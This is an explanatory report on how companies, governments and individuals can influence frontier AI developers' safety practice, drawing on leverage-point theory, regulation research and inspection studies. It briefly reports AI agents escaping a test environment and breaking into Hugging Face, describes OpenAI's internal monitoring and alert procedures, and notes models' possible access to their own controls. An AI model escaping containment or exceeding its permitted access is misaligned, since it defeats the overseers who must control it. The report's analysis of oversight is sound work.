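# Where influence over AI developers' safety practice lies: companies, governments or individuals

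## What counts as safety practice at an AI developer, and what is leverage over it?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the best known. Their safety practice is what they do to limit harm from those models. This covers how they test, safeguard and monitor the models, what they tell the public, and when they decide to wait or stop. Laws on such models are few and recent, so most of these decisions still fall to the companies. People who want to change the decisions can try to influence a developer's staff, the company itself, or governments, and they disagree about which of these is worth the effort.

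### The decisions that make up safety practice

Testing before release is the most familiar safety practice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run a set of automated tests on every covered model before releasing it. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they test it on five stages of the process, from the first idea to the release of the agent. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

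A developer also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. According to Blockport's secondhand summary, *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's guidance is to encrypt the weights of unreleased models and require several people to approve sensitive actions.

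Monitoring means watching what models do, including inside the company. OpenAI widened its monitoring in the summer of 2026, after its agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the new system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. If those find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

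Safeguards are the protections built into or around a model. OpenAI, for example, has a safeguard against adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the first one's outputs without permission. The second model may have the same abilities and none of the restrictions. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attackers recovered a model's hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the figures don't isolate the safeguards' effect because the model changed too.

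Disclosure usually takes the form of a system card, a document that a developer publishes alongside a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), for instance, states that GPT-5.4 Thinking was the company's first general-purpose model with protections for "High" cybersecurity capability.

The remaining decision is whether to delay, and delay is often the expensive choice. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was also holding off on its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

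These decisions place different demands on a developer. A system card takes some staff time, monitoring takes a fifth of the computing power it covers, and a pause delays the product. A developer under pressure is therefore likely to agree to disclosure well before it agrees to delay, so a change in its disclosure is weak evidence of a change in its willingness to pause.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began publishing these frameworks in 2023. METR, an organisation that also tests AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A full framework has three parts: a capability threshold, the safeguard that the threshold triggers, and a person or body who decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and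 whether the safeguard is good enough.

OpenAI's rules on cybersecurity tie the safeguards it must have to what a model can do. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can, for example, automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI then requires security controls, protections against misuse before outside release, and protections against the model itself misbehaving before large-scale use inside the company. A model reaches the next threshold, "Critical", if it can, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI had not yet worked out adequate safeguards for that level when it wrote the rules, so they required it to halt further development until it had.

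At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group judges from test results and other evidence whether a model has crossed a threshold, then recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The executives who answer for the product therefore also make the final decision before release, which matters to anyone trying to influence the company's safety practice.

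Other companies leave less to judgement. xAI's criterion for biology and chemistry, which METR reproduces, requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal benchmark. An outsider could check this number more easily than a holistic judgement, though xAI still chooses the queries.

Documents called frameworks also vary widely in strength. By METR's count, all twelve companies describe protections for released models and eleven describe security for weights, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. All twelve frameworks provide for their own revision. That last provision matters in practice. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun to rewrite its framework once it suspected that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical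 level in cybersecurity.

### Three levels, one inside another

An intervention is any deliberate act meant to change safety practice, and its level is where it acts. It can act on individuals, as when a colleague persuades an engineer to refuse a task, or on the organisation, as when a board adopts a new rule. It can also act through the state, using a statute, a regulator or a government contract.

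Governments don't train models, so they influence safety practice through companies, which act only through the people who work there. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose in May 2026, and the document also serves as the company's public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Whether these rules and documents change what happens during a training run depends on employees, such as the engineer who receives an alert and has half an hour to decide whether to stop the work.

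A legal requirement can lose force at each of these steps. A company can meet a duty to publish a framework by writing down what it already does, and OpenAI (2026) presented its document as an explanation of how its existing practices align with the new laws. In that case the law has changed what the company discloses and possibly nothing else, though it may still matter later because it also requires the company to comply with what it wrote. The state can also set a different threshold for harm than the company does. OpenAI's older framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while California's definition of catastrophic risk starts above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or above one billion dollars in damage.

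Individual employees can also influence a company's safety practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows any employee to report a suspected violation and to request a summary of a model's test results, with some limits for sensitive information. But an employee who uses these rights succeeds only if the company acts.

Several other actors have no direct say over a model but put pressure on one of the levels. Evaluators put pressure on the organisation. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to carry out embedded assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangement as a pilot. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the four can receive unreleased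 versions of models, source code and training data, depending on the assessment.

Journalists also put pressure on the organisation, mostly by comparing what it promised with the terms it offers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. In a news story carried by HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

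Investors also influence the organisation through the money they supply and the conditions they attach to it. Courts can apply the state's authority to a single company. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These are allegations, and OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Unlike a statute, which binds every developer it covers, a court order would bind only OpenAI.

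### Five grades of evidence

An observer who wants to know whether an intervention worked needs to see something change, and some changes prove more than others. From weakest to strongest, the grades are:

1. A statement. In September 2026, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company declared that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to codify this.
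2. A written rule, such as the instruction to halt development at the Critical threshold. A rule gives outsiders something to hold the company to, but the company can revise it.
3. Money or staff committed. The computing power that OpenAI spends on monitoring belongs here, since the company could have used it for something else.
4. Conduct, meaning what the developer does when the rule applies. The two-week pause in training is an instance.
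5. Fewer or smaller harms, which is the point of the whole exercise and the hardest grade to observe.

The grade is based on what changed, not on how well the change has been verified. The pause ranks as conduct, even though the public knows of it from OpenAI's own announcement. If an outside assessor confirmed the pause, the evidence for it would be more credible, but its grade would stay the same.

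Harm is also hard to count because some incidents go undetected. Bonta, as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, called the breach one of 80 known incidents. If that number doubled next year, an observer could not tell from the count alone whether OpenAI's models had become more dangerous or its wider monitoring had caught events that it used to miss. Test results like the fall from 54.0% to 0.2% avoid this problem, but they measure resistance to simulated attacks, so they do not reach the fifth grade.

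### Leverage

Leverage is the change in safety practice that an intervention causes, relative to the effort it takes. One can write it as

leverage = (probability of success × size of change × number of developers covered × duration) ÷ effort

with every term in the numerator measured against the counterfactual, that is, against what the developers would have done without the intervention. If a company would have adopted a rule anyway two years later, whoever brought it in early has gained two years, however long the rule lasts.

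The counterfactual, what the developer would have done without the pressure, is usually the hardest part to establish. OpenAI's embedded assessors arrived after three events: the Hugging Face breach, its rival Anthropic's announcement of a similar programme, and OpenAI's own agreement to independent assessments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment of September 2026. ITPro concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, but it quotes the company as saying only that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the accord. Any of the three events might have been enough alone, and working out which ones mattered requires process tracing, a step-by-step check of the causal story.

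An example with invented figures illustrates the formula. Suppose a group wants developers to monitor more of the training runs in which a model can use tools. It could organise a staff petition at one company, push for an internal rule there, or campaign for a law that covers five companies. Size is the percentage-point increase in the share of these runs that developers monitor, and effort is measured in person-years.

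| Intervention (all figures invented) | Probability | Size | Developers | Years | Effort | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff petition | 0.2 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Internal rule | 0.5 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Law | 0.1 | 30 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

The internal rule has an expected effect of 0.5 × 40 × 1 × 2 = 40, which is 20 per person-year for 2 person-years of work. The law has the largest expected effect of the three, at 60, but it takes five times as much work as the rule, so it has the smallest effect per person-year.

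If the law's chance of passing rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and nothing else changes, its leverage becomes 24 and it moves from last place to first. The two are level when the law's chance is one in three, and few people could say with confidence whether a given bill's chance is above or below that.

The rule's rank could change just as easily. If the company would have adopted the rule within six months anyway, the duration falls from two years to half a year, the leverage falls from 20 to 5, and the rule drops to the bottom. The law's score is similarly sensitive to the number of developers it affects. If three of the five would have monitored their runs without the law, it effectively covers two, and its score falls from 6 to 2.4.

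The formula also treats the three options as separate when they may not be. A failed petition might still make an internal rule more likely, but the table does not count that effect. Developers also react to one another. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI publicly admits the change and stays more protective than the rival. How long a rule lasts at one company can therefore depend on what the others do, so a campaigner who enters "2" in the years column is also guessing how competitors will behave.

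## How do scholars find the points where an organisation or industry can be moved?

Comparing interventions by their leverage requires a list of candidates and an estimate of what each one changes. Scholars of systems, accidents, regulation and organisations have mostly worked on the list, by mapping where a small effort might have a large effect. Estimating that effect requires other methods, which work only where somebody has already intervened.

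### Meadows's twelve leverage points

Donella Meadows, an American environmental scientist who built computer models of economies and ecosystems, wrote one of the best-known lists of places to intervene in a system. *Leverage Points* (1999) ranks twelve of them, from the weakest to the strongest. She describes a system as stocks (amounts of something, such as water in a reservoir), the flows that fill and drain them, and feedback loops, through which the level of a stock affects its own flows. David Abson and other sustainability researchers (2017) later sorted the twelve places into four groups. The table keeps Meadows's order and numbering. The examples in the last column are illustrations, since neither work is about AI.

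| Leverage point, weakest first | Abson's group | Illustration at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| 12. Numbers, such as taxes and standards | Parameters | Minutes that staff have to clear an alert |
| 11. Size of buffers relative to flows | Parameters | Spare computing power for extra safety tests |
| 10. Structure of material stocks and flows | Parameters | Which data centres hold copies of the weights |
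| 9. Length of delays relative to the speed of change | Feedbacks | Time between training a model and knowing what it can do |
| 8. Strength of balancing loops | Feedbacks | Monitoring that stops a run after a breach |
| 7. Gain of self-reinforcing loops | Feedbacks | Revenue from one model paying for a larger one |
| 6. Structure of information flows | Design | Who outside the test team sees the results |
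| 5. Rules, incentives and punishments | Design | Capability thresholds, or bonuses tied to launches |
| 4. Power to change the system's structure | Design | Authority to rewrite the safety framework |
| 3. Goals | Intent | Whether the company is trying to be first |
| 2. The mindset behind the goals | Intent | The belief that rivals would build the model anyway |
| 1. Power to step outside any mindset | Intent | Readiness to treat that belief as one view among several |

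Meadows ranked numbers lowest because changing them usually leaves the system working as before. A company that gives its staff 60 minutes to clear an alert instead of 30 still has the same monitors and reasons to launch. She guessed that people nonetheless give numbers up to 99% of their attention. Buffers and physical structures can matter more, but they are slow and expensive to change.

Feedback loops rank higher because they determine whether a system corrects itself. Meadows placed slowing a self-reinforcing loop above strengthening a balancing one, since self-reinforcing growth tends to outpace the controls on it. By that reasoning, slowing the cycle in which each model's revenue pays for a larger model would do more than improving the monitoring of any one model.

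Changing who has information is often cheap. Meadows told a story about a group of identical houses, in which households with the electricity meter in the front hall used about 30% less electricity than those with it in the basement. She ranked rules above information, and the power to change rules above the rules. Goals rank higher still, because people adapt everything lower in the ranking to serve them. Outsiders can't rely on a company's mission statement to learn its goals. *Conceptualizing the potential of entrepreneurship to shape urban sustainability transformations*, which applies the four groups to businesses, points out that people's conduct is often a better guide to their goals than their words.

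Meadows called the list "a work in progress" and warned that it was not a recipe for finding leverage points. She said items could move up or down the order in particular cases, and she expected systems to resist change most at the strongest points. Scholars have since cited the list thousands of times, but *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?* (Murphy, 2022) reports that nobody had formally tested it. Meadows based it on her own long experience and the comments of colleagues. The order is therefore a hypothesis, and it is not enough on its own to show that changing a company's mindset does more than changing its alert times.

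Murphy adds that leverage depends on who is intervening. A policymaker can change a rule far more easily than a student activist can, so the activist may achieve more at a weaker leverage point within reach. In terms of the leverage formula, Meadows ranked interventions mainly by the size of the change, but the probability of success and the effort required vary from person to person. An engineer might change an alert time in an afternoon but be unable to change the company's purpose over a whole career.

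Leverage points can also have their own leverage points. If a safety framework matters a great deal, for example, a campaigner can ask what would influence the few people who write it. Murphy also suggests looking for bottlenecks, which a change has to pass through. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may be one, because it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold.

A weak leverage point may still give access to a stronger one. Riechers, Schaal-Lagodzinski and colleagues (2025), in *‘Chains of leverage’ as way to identify and foster transformative potential*, turn this idea into a procedure. An analyst lists a system's parameters, feedbacks, designs and intents, then marks which of them dominate and which are weak or disruptive. The analyst then identifies which ones reinforce each other before choosing where to intervene, for example by supplying a missing link or weakening a harmful chain.

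Riechers and colleagues' main example is farming in southwestern Ethiopia. The national government pursued cash income and productivity, and its formal institutions and plans supported those goals. Local communities cared more about secure livelihoods and had long-standing customs of sharing labour and knowledge. The researchers found a coherent chain on each side, but the government's was stronger and its institutions were eroding the local ones. If frontier developers work the same way, a new safety rule will probably erode too when the company's goals, bonuses and revenue all favour speed. The researchers judged the strength of each chain from their long knowledge of the region, so their procedure makes an expert's reasoning easier to inspect but doesn't measure how much any link contributes.

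### Rasmussen's levels and the drift towards accidents

Meadows's list applies to any system. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who spent decades studying industrial risk at the Risø National Laboratory, modelled dangerous work specifically. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes several levels of people who control a hazardous process. Government passes laws, and regulators and industry associations turn them into more specific rules. Companies turn those rules into policy, managers turn policy into plans, and staff carry out the plans. Each level constrains the one below and fills in details that the level above left out. Information travels back up through logs, incident reports and safety reviews.

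Every level also faces outside pressure, such as public opinion for governments and markets for companies. The levels adjust at different speeds, with technology changing fastest, then management, then legislation.

Rasmussen described workers as operating within three boundaries: the company's financial failure, an unbearable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers steer work away from financial failure and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures push work towards the limit of safety. Campaigns for a better safety culture counter these pressures. People usually can't see exactly where the limit is, so Rasmussen's *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* called for visible indicators of the boundaries of safe conditions.

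Rasmussen illustrated the drift with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded trucks and excess passengers all affected the ship's stability. Managers moved the ship to a route with a different berth and put the crew under time pressure. People in separate departments made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen interpreted the court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl the same way.

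This account also changes how an investigator should interpret a broken rule. Accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70–80% of cases. But in normal work nobody follows every rule to the letter, and civil servants do so as a way to strike without walking out. After an accident, an investigator can almost always find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone did, but punishing that person leaves the pressure in place.

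A decision to release an AI model might go as follows in Rasmussen's terms. The case is invented.

1. Legislators require developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They leave the choice of tests to the companies, because the technology changes faster than a statute can.
2. A regulator has to decide what counts as compliance. It has few specialists, so it accepts a written summary of the tests.
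3. The company adopts a rule that no model may go out before staff have tested it "adequately" for dangerous capabilities.
4. A rival launches a strong model. Managers bring the release forward, which cuts the time for testing from eight weeks to three.
5. Staff drop the slowest tests, in which human experts work with the model for days, and rely on automated ones. The results fall below the threshold.
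6. Executives see a one-page summary with a reassuring result and approve the release.

Nobody in this story has clearly broken a rule, yet the margin of safety has shrunk. If no harm follows, managers are likely to plan the next release around three weeks.

Every step in the example is a possible place to intervene. The law could fix a minimum testing period, or the regulator could ask for the raw results. The company could define "adequately" and require the summary to list the tests that staff dropped. Listing them would make the boundary more visible to the people approaching it. Rasmussen would expect people to adapt to any of these changes, because he often found that they compensated for local safety improvements in ways nobody had predicted. For instance, if tests became faster, the company might launch earlier instead of testing more.

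Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI developers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) models a generic frontier developer that uses its own models internally. It uses the safety engineering techniques STECA and STPA, which look for ways that control over a process can fail, and FRAM, which examines how ordinary variations in work combine. The study is a proof of concept built from public documents, and its findings don't describe any particular company. It covers only the company itself, a narrower scope than Rasmussen's, so it can't compare a government's leverage with a manager's.

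The study does identify a feature that Rasmussen's factories and ferries lacked. AI models inside a developer may have permission to change the company's code, and perhaps even the systems that train and evaluate them. A map of control inside a developer therefore has to include the models' access to their own controls, and restricting that access is another candidate point of influence.

Rasmussen's evidence came largely from disasters. Many companies may have drifted in the same way without an accident, and court reports don't cover them. His model explains how pressure can defeat a rule, but not how often that happens or how much a particular remedy helps.

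### Regulators who escalate and employees who leave

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres, an American law professor, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, considered how a regulator should respond when a company doesn't comply. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At the wide base, where most cases should end, the regulator tries persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, then suspends the company's licence and, at the top, revokes it. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

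The regulator starts with persuasion because most companies will cooperate, and punishing those that would have done so anyway breeds resentment and wastes effort. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works better when everyone knows the regulator can escalate. For this to work, the regulator must be able to detect violations and its threats must be believable. A regulator that can do no more than fine a very rich company a small sum has no serious penalty to escalate to. For frontier AI, inspection powers and larger penalties are therefore candidates for influencing companies, even if a regulator seldom uses them.

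Ayres and Braithwaite also described "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules and the state punishes it for breaking them. California's Senate Bill 53 has a similar structure, but Ayres and Braithwaite's model requires the regulator to approve the rules first.

Employees can also influence an organisation by resigning, or by staying and objecting. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses to an organisation's decline exit and voice. Loyalty, he argued, makes people slower to leave and can keep them complaining for longer. He wrote mostly about customers and members, but a safety researcher can face the same choice.

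Exit can weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways kept performing badly even though trucks were taking their business. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain. Similarly, a developer may face less opposition after its most worried researchers resign. But managers also have more reason to listen to someone who could leave, especially someone they can't easily replace. Hirschman's theory allows for either result, and only evidence from resignations and protests could show which is more common at AI developers.

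### Do interventions on individuals distract from changing the system?

Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, two behavioural scientists who had promoted interventions aimed at individuals, questioned that approach in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). The i-frame treats a social problem as the result of individual choices and tries to improve those choices. The s-frame looks at the laws, taxes and institutions within which people choose. Chater and Loewenstein argued that work in the i-frame achieves little and draws attention away from the s-frame. They also argued that companies promote the i-frame when they want to avoid regulation, as when the oil company BP popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

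There is evidence for both parts of the argument. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) examined trials by two American "nudge units", teams that help governments influence behaviour without bans or large payments. The average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein (2019) tested for distraction in six experiments and found that people supported a carbon tax less when they were also offered a green energy nudge. Support no longer fell when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

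Applied to AI, the argument would count against training engineers in ethics or appealing to an executive's conscience. If a company's revenue depends on launching first, a more conscientious engineer still works to the same deadline. Worse, legislators might take the training as a sign that the company has dealt with the problem.

Chater and Loewenstein were writing mainly about consumers and citizens, each of whom makes up a tiny part of the total. But a frontier developer has few senior researchers, and some of them write the rules that everyone else works under, so persuading one of them can be an intervention on the system. Riechers and colleagues also allow that small adjustments can go on to unsettle a system's goals. For instance, a researcher's warning might give legislators a reason to act.

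The disagreement is therefore about whether work on individuals replaces or supports work on rules. The carbon tax experiments show that work on individuals can replace work on rules, but their participants were judging policies rather than working under them. To settle this for AI developers, researchers would have to find out whether rules became stricter or looser after employees acted.

### Two lists of candidates for AI

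*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021), by Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum, surveys what nine types of actor could do to improve how corporations govern AI. Three are inside the corporation: managers, workers and investors. The other six are corporate partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofit organisations, the public, the media, and governments.

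They illustrated these opportunities with cases, including Google's work on a Pentagon project, OpenAI's publication of potentially harmful research, and sales of facial recognition to police. They concluded that there are many ways to influence a company, especially when different actors work together, which is a good reason not to search for a single decisive level. But they chose the cases to show what can happen, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. Calculating one would also require counting the petitions and press stories that achieved nothing, which are less well recorded.

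In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk and colleagues (2024) instead asked 76 experts about 27 mitigations from earlier literature, meaning measures that might reduce large-scale risks from AI models. The experts judged how effective and how technically feasible each one was, and considered a broad range of them both effective and feasible. The three that stood out were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having third parties audit models before deployment, and assessing risks before deployment. Each had more than 60% agreement in all four areas of risk in the survey, and more than 40% of the experts included each one in their preferred combination of measures.

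Those percentages measure opinion. If 60% of experts agree that audits reduce a risk, audits may reduce it by a lot, a little or not at all. The experts may also have relied on the same small literature, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than that of 76 independent observers. They had few cases to learn from in 2024, when pre-deployment audits of frontier models were still new. The technical feasibility of a measure also does not show whether a company would agree to it.

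A more basic gap is that Uuk and colleagues asked which safety practices would reduce risk, but not what would make a developer adopt them. An outside audit could result from a law, a customer's contract, a board decision or a staff campaign, and its rating in the survey would be the same in each case. The survey therefore helps a campaigner decide which practices to demand, but not whom to press for them.

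### How to test a claimed effect

All the approaches described so far suggest points where an organisation or industry might be moved. Meadows, Abson, Rasmussen, Ayres and Braithwaite, and Hirschman give reasons to expect an effect at particular points. Chater and Loewenstein give a reason to doubt one kind of point, Cihon and his co-authors list who might act, and Uuk's group reports what experts expect. None of this work measures how an intervention affected a frontier developer. In *Causal logics and mechanisms in policy design*, Capano and Howlett observe that policy designers often neglect the causal chain that is supposed to produce a policy's effect, and so misjudge how well the policy could work.

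The simplest way to test a claimed effect is a before-and-after comparison. Suppose an attorney general writes to one developer asking it to test its models for longer, and the developer's testing period then rises from four weeks to eight. The apparent effect of the letter is four more weeks of testing. But something else might explain the change, such as a security breach in the same month or a model that took longer to test.

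A comparison between companies removes some of these explanations. Suppose that developers who received no letter went from an average of five weeks to seven over the same period. The estimated effect of the letter is then

(8 − 4) − (7 − 5) = 2 weeks

This estimate assumes that, without the letter, the company would have changed as much as the others did. The assumption fails if the company had just suffered a breach of its own. It also fails if the other developers read about the letter and extended their tests to avoid getting one, in which case two weeks would underestimate the letter's effect.

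The small number of frontier developers also makes it hard to tell whether an intervention worked. If there were twelve and one, chosen at random, received a letter that had no effect, that company would still have a one in twelve chance, or about 8%, of extending its testing more than any of the others. Random assignment, which researchers have used to study inspections in other industries, would rule out most other explanations but not chance. Officials also tend to write to companies already in trouble rather than choosing at random, and those companies may have been about to change anyway.

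Process tracing is an alternative when there are few cases. The investigator sets out the steps by which the intervention could have caused the change, does the same for rival explanations, and looks for evidence that would distinguish between them. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two of the most useful tests in his *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997).

A hoop test checks for evidence that should exist if a claim is true. If the letter caused the longer tests, the people who decided on them must have known about the letter beforehand. If they didn't, the claim is almost certainly false. Evidence that they knew would support the claim only slightly, since they might have read the letter and ignored it.

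In a smoking gun test, scholars look for evidence that would be very unlikely if the claim were false. An internal memo, for example, might show that managers had rejected longer tests in March and approved them in April because of the letter. Finding such a memo would make the claim much more credible, but failing to find one would weaken it only slightly, because managers often don't write down their reasons.

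The last two columns of the table show the difference in terms of probability. They use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and assume the investigator starts out thinking that the claim is as likely to be true as false.

| Test (figures invented) | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim if the evidence turns up | Probability if it doesn't |
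|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.42 |

The hoop test is most informative when the claim fails it, and the smoking gun test when the claim passes. Investigators can rarely give exact probabilities that a true or a false claim would pass these tests, but they need at least rough estimates to judge how strongly a piece of evidence counts for or against the claim.

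In a case such as the arrival of embedded evaluators at OpenAI, process tracing can establish that an intervention contributed, but rarely how much. An investigator who wants to enter a size in the leverage formula therefore still needs some kind of comparison. Process tracing also requires evidence about how people reached their decisions. At a frontier developer, much of that evidence is in internal messages, which outsiders seldom see unless a court orders their release or an employee passes them on.

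## What has changed safety practice in other dangerous industries?

Factories, chemical plants and power stations leave public records that frontier developers don't. These include injury claims and emissions reports, often going back decades. Researchers have used them to estimate how companies responded to pressure from inspectors, auditors or rivals. In the best studies, it was a matter of chance which companies came under pressure. Several of these studies also measure harm itself, which puts them in the strongest of the five grades of evidence.

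### Random inspections

California's workplace safety agency randomly chooses some of the workplaces it inspects. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) used data from 1996 to 2006 to compare 409 workplaces chosen this way with 409 similar ones that were not. All were single-site companies in high-injury industries. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%, relative to the comparison group. Sales, employment and the chance of staying in business showed no detectable change.

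Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the team had analysed the inspections as scientists analyse a clinical trial. The US Department of Labor was more cautious and rated the causal evidence "moderate" in a review with the same title as the study. The researchers knew which companies the agency had picked but not which companies it had picked from, so they built a comparison group from companies in the same industries and regions that had at least ten employees and no inspection in the previous two years. Some of these companies may have been randomly picked but not inspected, because inspectors had some discretion. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a serious bias less likely.

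The same three researchers later found a programme with a complete list. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, used a lottery to decide which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect. The study covered 13,251 workplaces, according to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the research. The workplaces selected by the lottery had 3% fewer injuries that kept someone off work, averaged over the year of the inspection and the next three. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), so the result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

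That 3% understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors reached only about 80% of the selected workplaces. Adjusting for this gives a 4% reduction, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. Inspectors also visited 24% of the unselected workplaces within the following three years, which further shrinks the measured difference between the two groups. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates a 9% reduction, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years.

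An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. That works out to about $4,250 for each serious injury prevented if the lower estimate of the inspections' effect is right, and about $1,400 if the higher one is. Johnson and his co-authors also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would help most. In the leverage formula, better targeting can double the size of the change with almost no additional inspection effort.

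### Press releases about violations

In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release whenever a company's violations led to a fine above a set level. According to Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming*, the threshold was $40,000 and the agency sent the releases to local media and trade publications. A company fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to study what happened at other workplaces.

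After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, others complied better with safety law and had fewer injuries. JLC's *Study*, a report in the construction trade press, puts the improvement in compliance at 73%. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the effect of one release. In an earlier draft (2017), he called this effect general deterrence, meaning that companies change their behaviour to avoid similar publicity.

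Publicity multiplies the effect of inspections that the state already carries out. The figure of 210 depends on those inspections, and publicity cannot replace them, because an inspector must find a violation before the agency can issue a press release about it.

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. If so, individuals help explain the effect of a policy that looks like government action alone. In its summary of the study, the American Economic Association warned that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce that effect.

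### Changing who pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Until researchers intervened, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300. Taking the pollution readings would have cost more, so auditors were presumably inventing some of them.

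Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part, and the researchers randomly assigned half of them to new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
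- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency returned unannounced to a random 20% of the readings and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched those checks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary) below what the technical agency measured. In 29% of cases they reported a reading within the legal limit when the true level was above it, and many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the change came from the incentives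 rather than from better auditors.

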